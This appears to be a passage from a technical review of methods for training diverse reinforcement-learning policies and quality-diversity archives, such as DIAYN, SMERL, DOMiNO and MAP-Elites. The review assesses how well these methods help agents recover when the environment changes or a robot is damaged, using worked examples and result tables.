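Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a diversity objective that many later methods use. In their method, known as DIAYN, a second network called the discriminator looks at each state the agent visits and tries to guess the code. It gives the correct code a probability q(z|s). The agent's reward at each step is:

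r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With five equally likely codes, the reward is log 5, or 1.61, when the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 100%. It is zero when that probability is 20%, the level of chance, and −3.0 when it is only 1%. The agent therefore gets the most reward by going where it doesn't go under the other codes. The two networks train together, and both do better as the codes become easier to tell apart.

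On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the code. The discriminator receives states rather than actions, so policies get no reward for using different actions to reach the same states. Policies can still share part of a route. When Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a hallway that led to a large room, it learned policies that all went down the hallway and then spread out in the room, because the later rewards made up for the low rewards in the hallway.

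DIAYN leaves out the task reward. A simulated two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but never in a straight line. Some policies solved standard tasks without ever being rewarded for them, but nothing in the objective favours those policies. Crossing by the bridge, sitting at home and walking in circles are easy to tell apart, so DIAYN rewards them equally. Because there are far more ways to miss the ferry than to catch it, an agent with five codes may use them all for behaviours that fail.

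### Paying for difference only when the plan works

Kumar and colleagues combined this reward with the task reward in a method called SMERL, short for structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. They began by writing down what a good set of policies, Π̄, would achieve across a set of changed test worlds, M′:

maximise over Π̄: min over M′ of [ max over π in Π̄ of R_M′(π) ]

R_M′(π) is the return of policy π in world M′. The inner part is the highest return that any policy in the set achieves in a given world. The minimum is the lowest of these returns across all the worlds, and training should choose the set that makes it as high as possible.

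Suppose either the bridge or the ferry may close, but never both, and a trip to a closed crossing returns 0. A set containing only the bridge policy scores 0, because its worst world has the bridge closed. A set containing only the ferry policy also scores 0. A set containing both policies scores 9, the return from the ferry when the bridge is closed. The formula assumes the agent can find its best policy in each world without losing any return during the search.

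A designer who doesn't know the test worlds can't optimise this directly. Kumar and colleagues therefore substituted a problem that involves only the training world, M:

maximise I(τ; z), subject to R_M(π_z) ≥ R_M(π\*) − ε for every z

I(τ; z) is the mutual information between the code and the agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The constraint requires every policy's return to be within ε of the best possible return. To put this into practice, they first train an ordinary soft actor-critic agent and use its return as the estimate of the best. They then train the agent with codes on this reward:

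r_SMERL = r + w · 1[R ≥ R\* − ε] · (log q(z|s) − log p(z))

The middle factor is 1 if the policy's return is close enough to the best and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on diversity. A policy that performs badly receives only the task reward, which pushes it to improve. Once it performs well enough, it also receives a reward for being recognisable. In the river example with ε = 1.5, the ferry's return of 9 is close enough to the best, but the return from sitting at home is not.

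When the environment changes, a SMERL agent runs each of its policies for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. It switches policies only between episodes, so it can't change plans partway through an attempt that is going wrong.

### Changes inside and outside the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues define the changes that SMERL should handle as those for which the best policy in the changed world was already within ε of the best return in training and follows the same trajectories in both worlds. Suppose the river can also be forded far upstream, for a return of 4, and ε is still 1.5.

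| Change | Best plan afterwards | Inside the set? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closes | The ferry, which returned 9 in training | Yes |
| The bridge and the ferry close | The ford, which returned 4 in training | No, its training return was too low |
| A tunnel opens, with a return of 12 | The tunnel | No, the same actions led into a hillside in training |
| The bridge closes and ice covers the ferry road | The ferry, with different steering | No, that steering led off the road in training |

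The agent can still succeed in some cases outside the set. After the tunnel opens, for example, it can still take the bridge and collect 10. But if both crossings are closed, it may be stuck because it has had no reason to learn the ford.

Kumar and colleagues justify SMERL by proving that the best policy for each world in the set is near-optimal in training, and that each near-optimal training policy is best in some world in the set. An agent that knew all the near-optimal policies would therefore know the best policy for every world in the set.

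This result requires at least as many codes as there are near-optimal policies, which is rarely practical. A street grid ten blocks by ten has 184,756 equally short routes between opposite corners. Five codes can cover only a tiny share of them, so the agent's chances of having an open route when a street closes depend on how well those five routes are spread out. If all five start on the same street, roadworks there block them all.

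### Five policies and five trials

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots: a half-cheetah that had to reach a goal, and a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper that had to move at a target speed. They trained each agent in an unchanged world, in three independent runs with different random seeds. They then put an obstacle in its way, pushed on a joint for a few time steps, or switched off some of the motors for up to 100 steps. Each agent had five policies and tried each one for one episode. The researchers then ran the selected policy five more times and averaged the results.

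Across all nine combinations of robot and change, SMERL did at least as well as soft actor-critic with either one policy or five. Five policies trained without a diversity reward beat a single policy in eight of the nine combinations, so part of the benefit comes from trying several policies and keeping the best. Adding the DIAYN reward to the task reward without the return condition gave less consistent results, though it beat SMERL on the walker with failed motors. An agent trained against an adversary withstood pushes and motor failures better than a single soft actor-critic policy, but did worse with obstacles. Under the largest changes, every method failed on most tests.

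Each policy's return shows more directly whether the spare plans mattered. The table lists these returns for one SMERL agent on the half-cheetah task, where values closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | **−72** |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | **−84** |
| 300 | **−223** | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
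| 500 | −869 | −528 | **−284** | −1,196 | −670 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | **−770** | −1,759 | −914 |
| 900 | −1,249 | **−1,238** | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best in training but came fourth at a force of 300, where policy 1 lost only about half as much. At 500, policy 3 was the best, though it had been the worst in training. A designer who kept only the best performer from training would have discarded it. At 900, all five did badly and choosing between them made little difference.

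These figures come from a single training run, so some of the variation may be noise. For example, policy 3 scored better at 500 than at 300. The hopper gave a clearer example, also from one run. The policy that scored best in training fell from 664 to 191 under the strongest push with individual results available, while another policy still scored 635. On the half-cheetah's obstacle tests, policy 5 was best at every height listed, so the other four policies gave no advantage there.

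Another weakness is that Kumar and colleagues chose the settings ε and w by testing agents on the half-cheetah with one particular obstacle, so the method was tuned using a changed environment. They kept the same settings for the other robots and changes, which makes those results more convincing.

### Differences that don't matter

A discriminator may easily tell two policies apart even when they amount to the same plan. Suppose one code sends the agent along the left pavement of the bridge and another along the right. The discriminator can identify each with certainty, so both policies earn the full diversity reward, and both fail when the bridge closes. Moving the policies further apart wouldn't increase the reward, because with five codes it can't exceed 1.61 a step. SMERL's return condition doesn't prevent this and may even encourage it, because changing pavement barely reduces the return,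 while changing to the ferry reduces it by a tenth.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged the problem and tried to reduce it by making each policy as random as possible while keeping it recognisable. A more random policy visits a wider range of states, so the policies must be further apart to remain distinguishable. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) gives the example of a robot that shows which skill it is using by raising its arm 9 cm or 10 cm, and adds noise to the discriminator's input so that such small differences no longer distinguish skills. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that small differences, such as a change in joint angles, are usually easier to learn than large movements. Its method rewards the agent for travelling far on a learned map of the states that cannot exaggerate small differences.

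Another remedy is to reward distance between policies directly. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, describe each policy by its average features, ψ, such as the average positions and velocities of a robot's joints. Each policy i earns a reward for moving away from its nearest neighbour, j:

r_diversity = φ(s) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ(s) stands for the features of the current state. For example, if policy i already leans further forward than its neighbour, it earns more by leaning even further. A second version multiplies the reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the current distance between the two policies and ℓ₀ is a target distance. This factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target and −7 at twice the target, so policies that are too far apart are rewarded for moving closer together.

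How well a distance measure separates two policies depends on the features it compares. An agent that circles a block clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise can have the same average position and velocity, although a barrier just to the left of the start would stop only one of them. In *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022) instead compare paths through the state space and penalise a new policy for staying close to the expected path of an earlier one. Their test case is a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The best policy speeds up and passes in front of the first oncoming car, and the fallback slows down and passes between two cars. The fallback may be safer if the sensors start to locate the other cars less precisely. The two plans differ in timing,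 so a measure based only on the car's route through the junction would not distinguish them.

The problem remains in work from 2026. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a small population of separate policies to maximise:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²)

The second sum runs over all pairs of policies. Each policy has a quality f, which is its return, and a behaviour descriptor b, a few numbers that describe how it behaves. The scale ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be before they stop counting as duplicates. Two identical policies that each return 10 score 20 − 10 = 10, the same as one of them alone. If their descriptors are a distance ℓ apart instead, the score rises to 16.3.

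Hedayatian and colleagues applied the method, RePPO, to robots, Atari games and small language models that solve mathematics problems. For the language models, the descriptors measured the use of Python code, explicit checking, mathematical typesetting and structured formatting. The five versions of each model became easy to tell apart, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the versions differed mostly in presentation rather than strategy. Presenting a solution differently does not help when the method behind it fails.

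### How much worse can a spare plan be?

The choice of ε determines which plans the agent can learn. With ε below 1, the ferry earns no diversity reward. Including the ford requires an ε of at least 6, which also admits every slow or wasteful way of using the bridge that returns at least 4. The agent may then fill its five codes with these variations on the bridge route. But the ford is the only useful plan when the bridge and ferry are both closed, so a strict limit on lost return excludes the plans that matter in the worst emergencies.

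Kumar and colleagues set ε to 10%, 20% and 30% of the ordinary agent's return, and 10% gave the most robust policies. The results were sensitive to ε, especially in the obstacle tests. The weight w also needs tuning. Zahavy and colleagues found that the weight that worked best for a SMERL-style reward with ten policies produced no diversity with sets of other sizes.

DOMiNO adjusts the weight automatically. One policy trains on the task reward alone, and every other policy must reach a chosen fraction of its return, such as 90%. While a policy falls short, the algorithm increases the weight on its task reward. Once the policy reaches the required return, the algorithm shifts weight towards diversity. When a simulated walker had to stand, this method gave a smooth trade-off between return and diversity. A fixed mixture of the two rewards jumped from diverse policies that stood badly to policies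 that stood well but were all alike. With DOMiNO, the designer doesn't need to tune w but must still choose the fraction.

RePPO's formula for balancing task reward and diversity can favour a policy getting worse at the task, because it penalises duplicates more heavily when they perform well. In a group of four identical policies, for example, it gives each policy's task reward a weight of −0.5. Hedayatian and colleagues found that these negative weights led to degenerate behaviour that the policies couldn't easily recover from, so they fixed the weight on the task reward at one and let only the diversity term vary.

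*Diversity for Contingency* (2023) restricts which actions each new policy may take. The agent first learns one policy normally, then a second that, in every state, can choose only actions the first was unlikely to take. A third policy must avoid the likely actions of both, and so on. Each policy still maximises the task reward within its restrictions, so the method needs no diversity reward to balance against it.

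However, this restriction can be too strict. The bridge and ferry routes might share a narrow road to the junction, and a policy that had to act differently in every state could not follow that road in the same way. The method also sets no minimum return, so later policies may perform poorly. *Diversity for Contingency* does let the agent change plans during an attempt. When it detects trouble, it backtracks for a fixed number of steps, follows a spare policy for another fixed number, and then returns to the best policy. This worked in a simple navigation world, where the researchers chose both numbers by hand.

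*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores sets of actions against many possible reward functions instead of one, so a varied policy can be the best answer without a separate bonus for variety. This is closer to option value than such a bonus is, since a second plan is worth having because the agent is unsure what will be rewarded.

### Finding the alternatives

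A diversity reward can reinforce only behaviour the agent has already tried. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) argue that this is a serious limit in robot manipulation, where a different solution often requires a different sequence of contacts. Small random changes to a push rarely turn it into a push from the other side of the object.

One method finds whole movements before training any policies. An evolutionary search varies smooth curves that describe a robot's motion, keeping the movements different from one another and their returns close to the best. These movements run from start to finish without reacting to what happens, so a second stage trains policies that do react. Half of each training batch comes from the policies' own recent experience and half from the best stored movements.

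Braun and colleagues compared this two-stage method with DOMiNO on four tasks, giving both the same number of environment steps. DOMiNO found only a few of the paths through a maze, while the two-stage method found almost all of them. The two-stage method was also the only one that learned to push a cube towards four different sides of a table. The second stage still needed the diversity reward, because policies that trained on the varied movements without it became more alike. The experiments measured variety and return, so they show that the agent can find more plans, but not how well those plans work when conditions change.

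Looking for varied plans can also help an agent explore and find a better one. When Hedayatian and colleagues trained policies independently on the Atari game Seaquest, all of them patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some of its policies towards shallower water. In four of five runs, its best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every independently trained one.

A designer with a map of the environment can search more systematically. Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, divide the space into square cells and join neighbouring cells into corridors. For each corridor, they train the agent on a modified task. Leaving the corridor ends the episode with no further reward, and reaching the far end gives a reward equal to what the best policy could earn from there. The resulting plan is to follow the corridor for as long as possible and then switch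 to the best policy.

The plan's true expected return is guaranteed to be at least its expected return in the modified task, because the real agent can carry on after leaving the corridor instead of getting nothing. A designer can therefore safely accept any corridor whose modified return is high enough. A second result gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the far end without leaving the corridor. Both results apply only to the original environment, so neither bounds a plan's performance after a change.

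In two dimensions, each cell added to a corridor multiplies the number of possible corridors by about four, so there are about a million corridors of ten cells. Brindise and colleagues reduce the search by skipping all extensions of a corridor once it fails the return test. They demonstrated this on a small grid, and their aim was to show a human operator the available routes. Lecerf and colleagues suggest choosing the number of policies based on how many kinds of change the designer expects, which again requires some foresight.

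### Paying for the trials

Even a well-chosen set of policies is useful only if the agent can find the right one after a change. SMERL tries them all, which takes one episode per policy. Five attempts are very few compared with retraining, but some will fail, and failures are much less acceptable for a car turning across traffic than for a simulated cheetah.

Trying each policy only once can also mislead the agent. Suppose that after a change, one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%. An agent that tries each once, and breaks ties at random, will choose the worse policy 30% of the time. With ten trials of each, the chance of a mistake falls to about 2%, but the agent needs twenty attempts.

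Zahavy and colleagues used the procedure that needs more trials. They ran each of DOMiNO's ten policies ten times in the changed world, chose the best, and evaluated it over 40 more episodes. On a simulated walker, across 20 training runs, the chosen policy matched an ordinary agent when the change was small and scored 1.5 to 2 times as much when the change was large. This is firmer evidence than SMERL's three runs, but the agent needed 100 trial episodes to choose a policy.

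Human demonstrations can replace some of the trials. *From Noise to Control* (2026) trains an agent on demonstrations instead of rewarding diversity, and arranges the agent's codes to match the shape of the behaviour. In tests on eight robot manipulation tasks with changed constraints, the method succeeded 95% of the time on average, more than 50 percentage points above the next-best one. When a test ruled out every behaviour in the training data, the robot needed one new demonstration from a person, and adjusted its code to produce the new behaviour.

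## Does searching for many good behaviours help after something breaks?

SMERL and DOMiNO train a handful of policies and reward them for differing from one another. Quality-diversity search divides behaviour into hundreds or thousands of kinds and stores the best solution it finds for each in an archive indexed by behaviour. A robot that loses a leg could search this archive for a way of walking that hardly uses that leg.

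### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the best-known algorithm of this type, MAP-Elites. The designer first chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a behaviour descriptor, such as how much the robot uses each leg. Cutting each number in the descriptor into intervals divides the space of behaviours into a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random solutions in the grid and then repeats four steps:

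1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its solution.
2. Make a random change to the copy.
3. Test the changed copy, recording its performance and its descriptor.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. Store the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant, and otherwise discard it.

For a two-legged robot, the descriptor could be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Splitting each share at 50% gives four cells. The search starts from one random gait, A.

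| Step | Gait | Left foot down | Right foot down | Speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, random | 70% | 60% | 0.20 | Stored in an empty cell |
| Update 1 | B, changed copy of A | 20% | 80% | 0.05 | Stored in another empty cell |
| Update 2 | C, changed copy of A | 65% | 70% | 0.15 | Discarded: same cell as A, but slower |
| Update 3 | D, changed copy of B | 55% | 75% | 0.25 | Replaces A: same cell, but faster |

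The archive now holds B and D. B is a slow hop, mostly on the right foot, and a search for the single fastest gait would have discarded it at the first update. But B led to D, which is faster than A. If the left leg fails, B may also be the only stored gait that still moves the robot.

Under a strict limit on lost return, SMERL gives the agent no reason to learn to ford the river. In MAP-Elites, a solution competes only with others in its own cell. If fording has a cell to itself, the archive keeps the best way of fording, even if it earns much less return than using the bridge. But the archive can also fill up with plans too poor to use.

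Some cells may also stay empty, either because no solution behaves that way or because the search fails to find one. The algorithm makes only random changes, so it needs many tests. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) suggest that it works because good solutions of different kinds probably share many settings, so a small change to one can produce a good solution of another kind.

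### A six-legged robot loses a leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a real six-legged robot for damage. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, has a slow stage in a simulator before deployment and a fast stage on the robot after something breaks.

The robot has 18 motors, and its gait is defined by 36 numbers, six for each leg, that set the size, timing and shape of the joints' swings. The descriptor is the share of time each of the six legs touches the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ or 15,625 cells. Performance is the distance walked in five seconds. The researchers ran 40 million tests on a simulated, undamaged robot. The tests took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced about 13,000 different gaits. A separate comparison gave MAP-Elites and random sampling 20 million tests each.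 The gaits MAP-Elites stored averaged 0.22 metres per second and the fastest reached 0.40, compared with 0.06 and 0.21 for random sampling.

After damage, the robot searches the archive by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good candidate with few expensive tests. It keeps an estimate of each gait's speed and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The estimates start at the simulated speeds. The robot tests a promising gait, measures its real speed with a depth camera, and corrects the estimates for that gait and for similar ones. After one test, and ignoring measurement noise, the new estimate for gait x is:

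μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, x₁) · (y₁ − P(x₁))

Here P(x) is the simulated speed of gait x, x₁ is the gait the robot tested, and y₁ is the measured speed of x₁. The number k is 1 when x is the tested gait and close to 0 when x uses the legs very differently.

Suppose the archive holds three gaits with simulated speeds of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.30. The robot tests the first and reaches only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.30. The second gait uses the legs in a similar way, with a k of 0.5, so its estimate drops by half the shortfall, to 0.23. The third uses them very differently and keeps its estimate of 0.30, so the robot tries it next, skipping the second gait without testing it. In the real archive, a single test noticeably changed the estimates for about a tenth of the gaits.

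For each test, the robot picks the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where σ(x) is the uncertainty. The weight on uncertainty is small because most of the exploring already happened in simulation. The search ends when the fastest measured speed reaches 90% of the highest estimate left in the archive. In the example, if the third gait reaches 0.28, no other estimate is higher, so the robot stops. The researchers also set a limit of 20 tests, which the robot reached in only 2 of 240 runs.

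Those 240 runs covered six conditions, with five runs per condition for each of eight independently built archives. The baseline is a standard hand-designed gait that alternates between two sets of three legs. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 (0.26–0.36) |
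| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 (0.18–0.31) |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 (0.12–0.24) |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 (0.21–0.33) |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot adapted in a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials, without diagnosing what had broken. The slowest runs took a little over two minutes. With one leg cut to half its length, the robot walked as fast as an intact robot using the hand-designed gait.

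### Why searching the raw settings failed

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it wasn't designed for a broken robot. Comparing the full method with versions that lack some of its parts is a more demanding test. Cully and colleagues did this in simulation, removing each of the robot's six legs in turn and running each version 480 times. One alternative was policy gradient, which estimates which small changes would help and then makes them.

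| What the robot searched | How it searched | Median speed after 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Bayesian optimisation with simulated speeds | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive | Random choice, keeping the fastest | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive | Bayesian optimisation without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive | Policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 36 raw settings | Bayesian optimisation | 0.04 | 0.08 |
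| 36 raw settings | Policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Searching the raw settings failed because they have far too many combinations, and few produce good walking. Trying two values for each of the 36 settings would take about 69 billion trials. Policy gradient used 15 trials to estimate a single direction for changing the settings, so it could make only one update in 17 trials.

Seventeen trials are too few to explore even the six descriptors, since testing every combination of just two values for each would take 64 trials. But the archive contains thousands of gaits that worked well on the intact robot, and enough of them still work after damage that even a poorly informed search finds a useful one. Picking gaits at random from the archive gave about four-fifths of the full method's speed, so most of the benefit came from having many good gaits, and less came from searching them cleverly.

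The simulated speeds look especially useful in this comparison because the test robot was the same simulator with a leg removed and noise added to the measurements. A real robot differs from its simulator even when undamaged. The trials on the physical robot are better evidence that the method can handle simulator error, because the robot corrected its estimates as it went. That works if some of the stored gaits transfer to the real robot, but all 13,000 may slip if the simulator gets friction badly wrong.

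### Who chooses the descriptors?

Leg contact is a convenient descriptor for a robot that may lose a leg, because some cells hold gaits that barely use the lost leg. But a designer who must predict the damage to choose the descriptor gains little over writing a contingency plan.

Results from the six-legged robot suggest that recovery doesn't depend heavily on choosing the right descriptor. Cully and colleagues built archives with ten descriptors other than leg contact, including the robot's tilt, its energy use and how far it strayed from a straight line. After 17 trials in simulation, all of them led to median speeds within 17% of the 0.24 that leg contact achieved in that experiment. Drawing six measurements at random from a list of 63 led to 0.23. Those draws often included information about individual legs, since 48 of the 63 measurements describe a single leg. But straying from a straight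 line doesn't measure individual legs, and it did as well as leg contact.

Descriptors mattered much more in *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025), which searched for neural-network policies. On a simulated two-legged walker, before anything changed, the best policy in an archive based on foot contact had a return of 7, compared with 239 for the best policy found with the paper's own method, also called AutoQD. One likely reason is the size of the search. AutoQD and the foot-contact method each tested at most 160,000 policies, while Cully and colleagues ran 3 million tests to build each archive in their descriptor comparison, on a controller with only 36 settings.

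AutoQD works out its descriptors from the behaviour it finds. It first summarises each policy as a list of 100 numbers:

ψ = average over runs of (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here φ passes the state and action at step t through 100 random cosine waves, and γ makes later steps count slightly less. Policies that visit the same states and take the same actions equally often get the same list. The distance between two lists approximates a standard measure of how much the policies' behaviour differs, and the approximation improves with more runs and waves.

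A list of 100 numbers is too long to index a grid, so AutoQD finds the four directions along which the stored policies vary most, giving better policies more weight, and uses those directions as the descriptors. It recalculates them five times as the archive grows. It also replaces purely random changes with a search that learns which changes tend to improve the archive.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis then changed the walker's mass and the friction of the ground. They scored each method by the area under its best policy's performance curve across the changes. AutoQD scored about 9% higher than the next-best method for both friction and mass. They also counted the policies that kept at least 90% of the best return any method had achieved before the changes. AutoQD generally had the most such policies. With a 70% threshold, a competing method that compresses whole trajectories with a neural network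 often had more.

Counting the policies that still work after a change shows that an archive contains good ones, but an agent still has to find them. In the unchanged world, the average policy in AutoQD's archive returned −33, so a random pick would often fail. The six-legged robot could choose at random and still do fairly well because its archive held mostly good gaits. The comparison with smaller sets of policies is also uneven, since SMERL had ten policies and AutoQD's grid had room for 10,000.

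Learned descriptors can also narrow the search. On the half-cheetah, AutoQD found many ways of sliding along the ground with small leg movements. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suggest that such stable behaviours are easy to find early, and that the descriptors then mostly capture variations on them. The archive then has many cells for different kinds of sliding and few for running.

### Why archives can't describe everything

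Adding more descriptors would distinguish more kinds of behaviour, but the number of cells in the grid grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With five intervals for each descriptor, six descriptors give 15,625 cells and twelve give 244 million. Using ten intervals instead of five would give the six-descriptor grid a million cells. A larger grid takes more tests to fill, and more memory and time to store and search.

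One remedy is to fix the number of cells in advance. Vassiliades and Mouret describe a version of MAP-Elites that spreads a set of points across the behaviour space and assigns each behaviour to the nearest point, an arrangement called a Voronoi tessellation. Adding descriptors then doesn't enlarge the archive, but each cell has to cover a wider range of behaviour. Two plans that fail for different reasons may fall in the same cell, which keeps only the better one.

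More descriptors can also lower the average quality. If half of the behaviours along each dimension work well, and the dimensions are independent, the share that works well falls from one in two with one descriptor to one in sixteen with four. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis raised the number of descriptors from one to four on the two-legged walker, the archive became more diverse and its average return fell.

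### Archives for a changing sequence of tasks

The six-legged robot used a fixed archive built for a single task. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, asked whether archives help an agent that must learn one task after another and later return to earlier ones. Their method, TeLAPA, trains a policy on each task with PPO, then randomly changes the policy's network and stores about 256 competent policies that behave differently.

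When another task begins, TeLAPA picks a varied group of policies from all its archives, trains each briefly, and then fully trains the most promising one. It therefore retrains an old policy for the new task, whereas the six-legged robot could use a stored gait unchanged.

TeLAPA computes its descriptors with a learned network. Learning a new task changes that network, so the positions of old policies in the archive go out of date, which doesn't happen with a hand-chosen grid. TeLAPA trains the network to keep its descriptions of some reference episodes stable, then recalculates every stored policy's position from saved recordings of its behaviour.

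Lillo and Cheney tested this on five small grid-world tasks, such as fetching an object or unlocking a door. The agent faced all five in order and then all five again. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Success rate | Steps to regain competence on a repeated task | Tasks above the required standard at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeLAPA | 71% | 3.4 million | 25% |
| One policy, trained continually | 59% | 6.6 million | 14% |
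| One stored policy per task | 53% | 5.5 million | 24% |
| TeLAPA without descriptor updates | 51% | 5.6 million | 12% |

TeLAPA had the highest success rate, but the differences in relearning time are uncertain because the confidence intervals extend about two million steps either way. TeLAPA forgot old tasks about as badly as the single policy did. Its advantage came from learning more tasks and relearning them sooner. Updating the descriptors mattered a great deal with this order of tasks but hardly at all when the researchers scrambled the order.

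The experiment also tested whether saving only the best policy for each task is enough. In 35.5% of the pairings of an old task with a new one, a policy that was nearly as good as the best on the old task did better than it on the new one. Luck probably accounts for some of these cases, since the comparison picks the highest score from many noisy tests. Even so, the result supports storing alternatives, because the ranking on an old task is a poor guide to which policy will be useful later. SMERL's half-cheetah results hint at the same thing, since the policy that did worst in training did best under a strong push.

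More variety did not always help. When the researchers bred new policies partly from other tasks' archives, the success rate fell from 71% to between 60% and 64%. In another test, they gave every method a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. A single policy, with its weights shrunk and noise added before each new task, then reached 72%, compared with 68% for TeLAPA. These figures are too close to show which method is better, but they suggest that better exploration can provide some of the benefits of an archive.

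TeLAPA did less well on simulated robots whose grip on the ground changed. A single continually trained policy performed better on average on the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker, scoring 0.88 on the walker against TeLAPA's 0.78. On the one-legged hopper, TeLAPA was only slightly ahead on average, though it kept much more of its skill when old conditions returned. Starting again from an archive may help little when a change is mild enough for the current policy to adjust to it.

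The archives required moderately more time and much more memory. In the grid worlds, TeLAPA took 30% longer than training one policy and used 86 million extra environment steps. Its memory use peaked at 53 gigabytes, compared with 10 for the single policy.

### Building an archive without knowing when the world changes

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) presents the Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent, which has to detect changes itself, whereas TeLAPA receives a signal when a new task begins. The agent evolves a population of small neural networks by random change and selection. It stores frozen copies of successful networks, each labelled with the physics in which it worked. Because evolution already tests many networks, the agent doesn't need to train these stored policies separately.

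When the physics changes, the agent tries to recognise the new conditions. In CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart, it compares how well its models of past conditions predict what is happening now. On the half-cheetah, it makes a set pattern of movements and measures how the body responds. It combines this evidence with recent returns to choose a stored network. If returns stay low, it tests more networks for longer and makes bigger changes to them.

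The agent trained in turn on three versions of CartPole with different gravity and other physical settings. It averaged 83.2% success over 30 repeats on five test versions, some of them new to it. But it adapted more slowly than PPO on CartPole and earned lower returns than soft actor-critic on the half-cheetah. Vicco Zarate and Vicco did not compare it with TeLAPA or other methods designed to prevent forgetting. The agent also needs to reset the environment to test its networks, which a stuck robot can't do.

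If policies are labelled by the physical conditions they suit, an agent can quickly find the right one when old conditions return. The labels help less with a new kind of damage, because none of them match. An archive indexed by behaviour doesn't record which policy suits which conditions, so the agent must run trials, but the archive can contain a useful gait for damage that nobody has seen before. An agent could keep both indexes for the same set of policies.

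In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for variety earlier, in how the policies learn. Each candidate has its own critic, its own store of experience and a mask that switches off part of its network. Candidates with different masks can represent different policies, and their separate critics push them in different directions. The archive favours candidates that differ from existing ones in behaviour, network structure or the critic's estimates. In tests on simulated robots, the finished archive offered usable alternatives when the researchers changed which behaviour they required, but these tests don't show whether the agent can recover from damage.

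### When no stored behaviour works

All the plans in a large archive can share the same weakness. All 13,000 gaits of the six-legged robot came from the same simple controller, which cannot keep the legs vertical on sloping ground. In simulation, damaged robots on slopes of up to 10 degrees in either direction found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 trials. On steeper slopes they walked more slowly and needed more trials. Cully and colleagues attributed this mainly to the controller and the robot's limited sensors, so more gaits of the same type would not have solved the problem.

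The failure was clearer on a robot arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers damaged the arm in 14 ways, such as jamming a joint or shifting its angle, and tested each kind of damage with 15 different archives of more than 11,000 arm positions. For 12 kinds of damage, the gripper got within 5 cm of the centre of the bin in every run. For the other two, it did so in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the archive did not contain the positions that would have worked.

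The failure was largely due to the descriptor, which recorded only where the gripper ended up, so each cell held a single way of reaching one spot. MAP-Elites kept the posture that spread the bend most evenly across the joints and discarded the others as duplicates, even though some of them might still have reached the bin with the damaged joint.

The walking robot's stopping rule doesn't detect this kind of failure. Its target is 90% of the best remaining estimate, which falls as tests go badly. If no stored gait works, the robot ends up with the fastest one it has tried, even if that gait barely moves it. To recognise that it has no viable plan and call for help, the robot would also need a minimum acceptable speed.

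## Why does reinforcement learning narrow a language model to one strategy, and can that be prevented?

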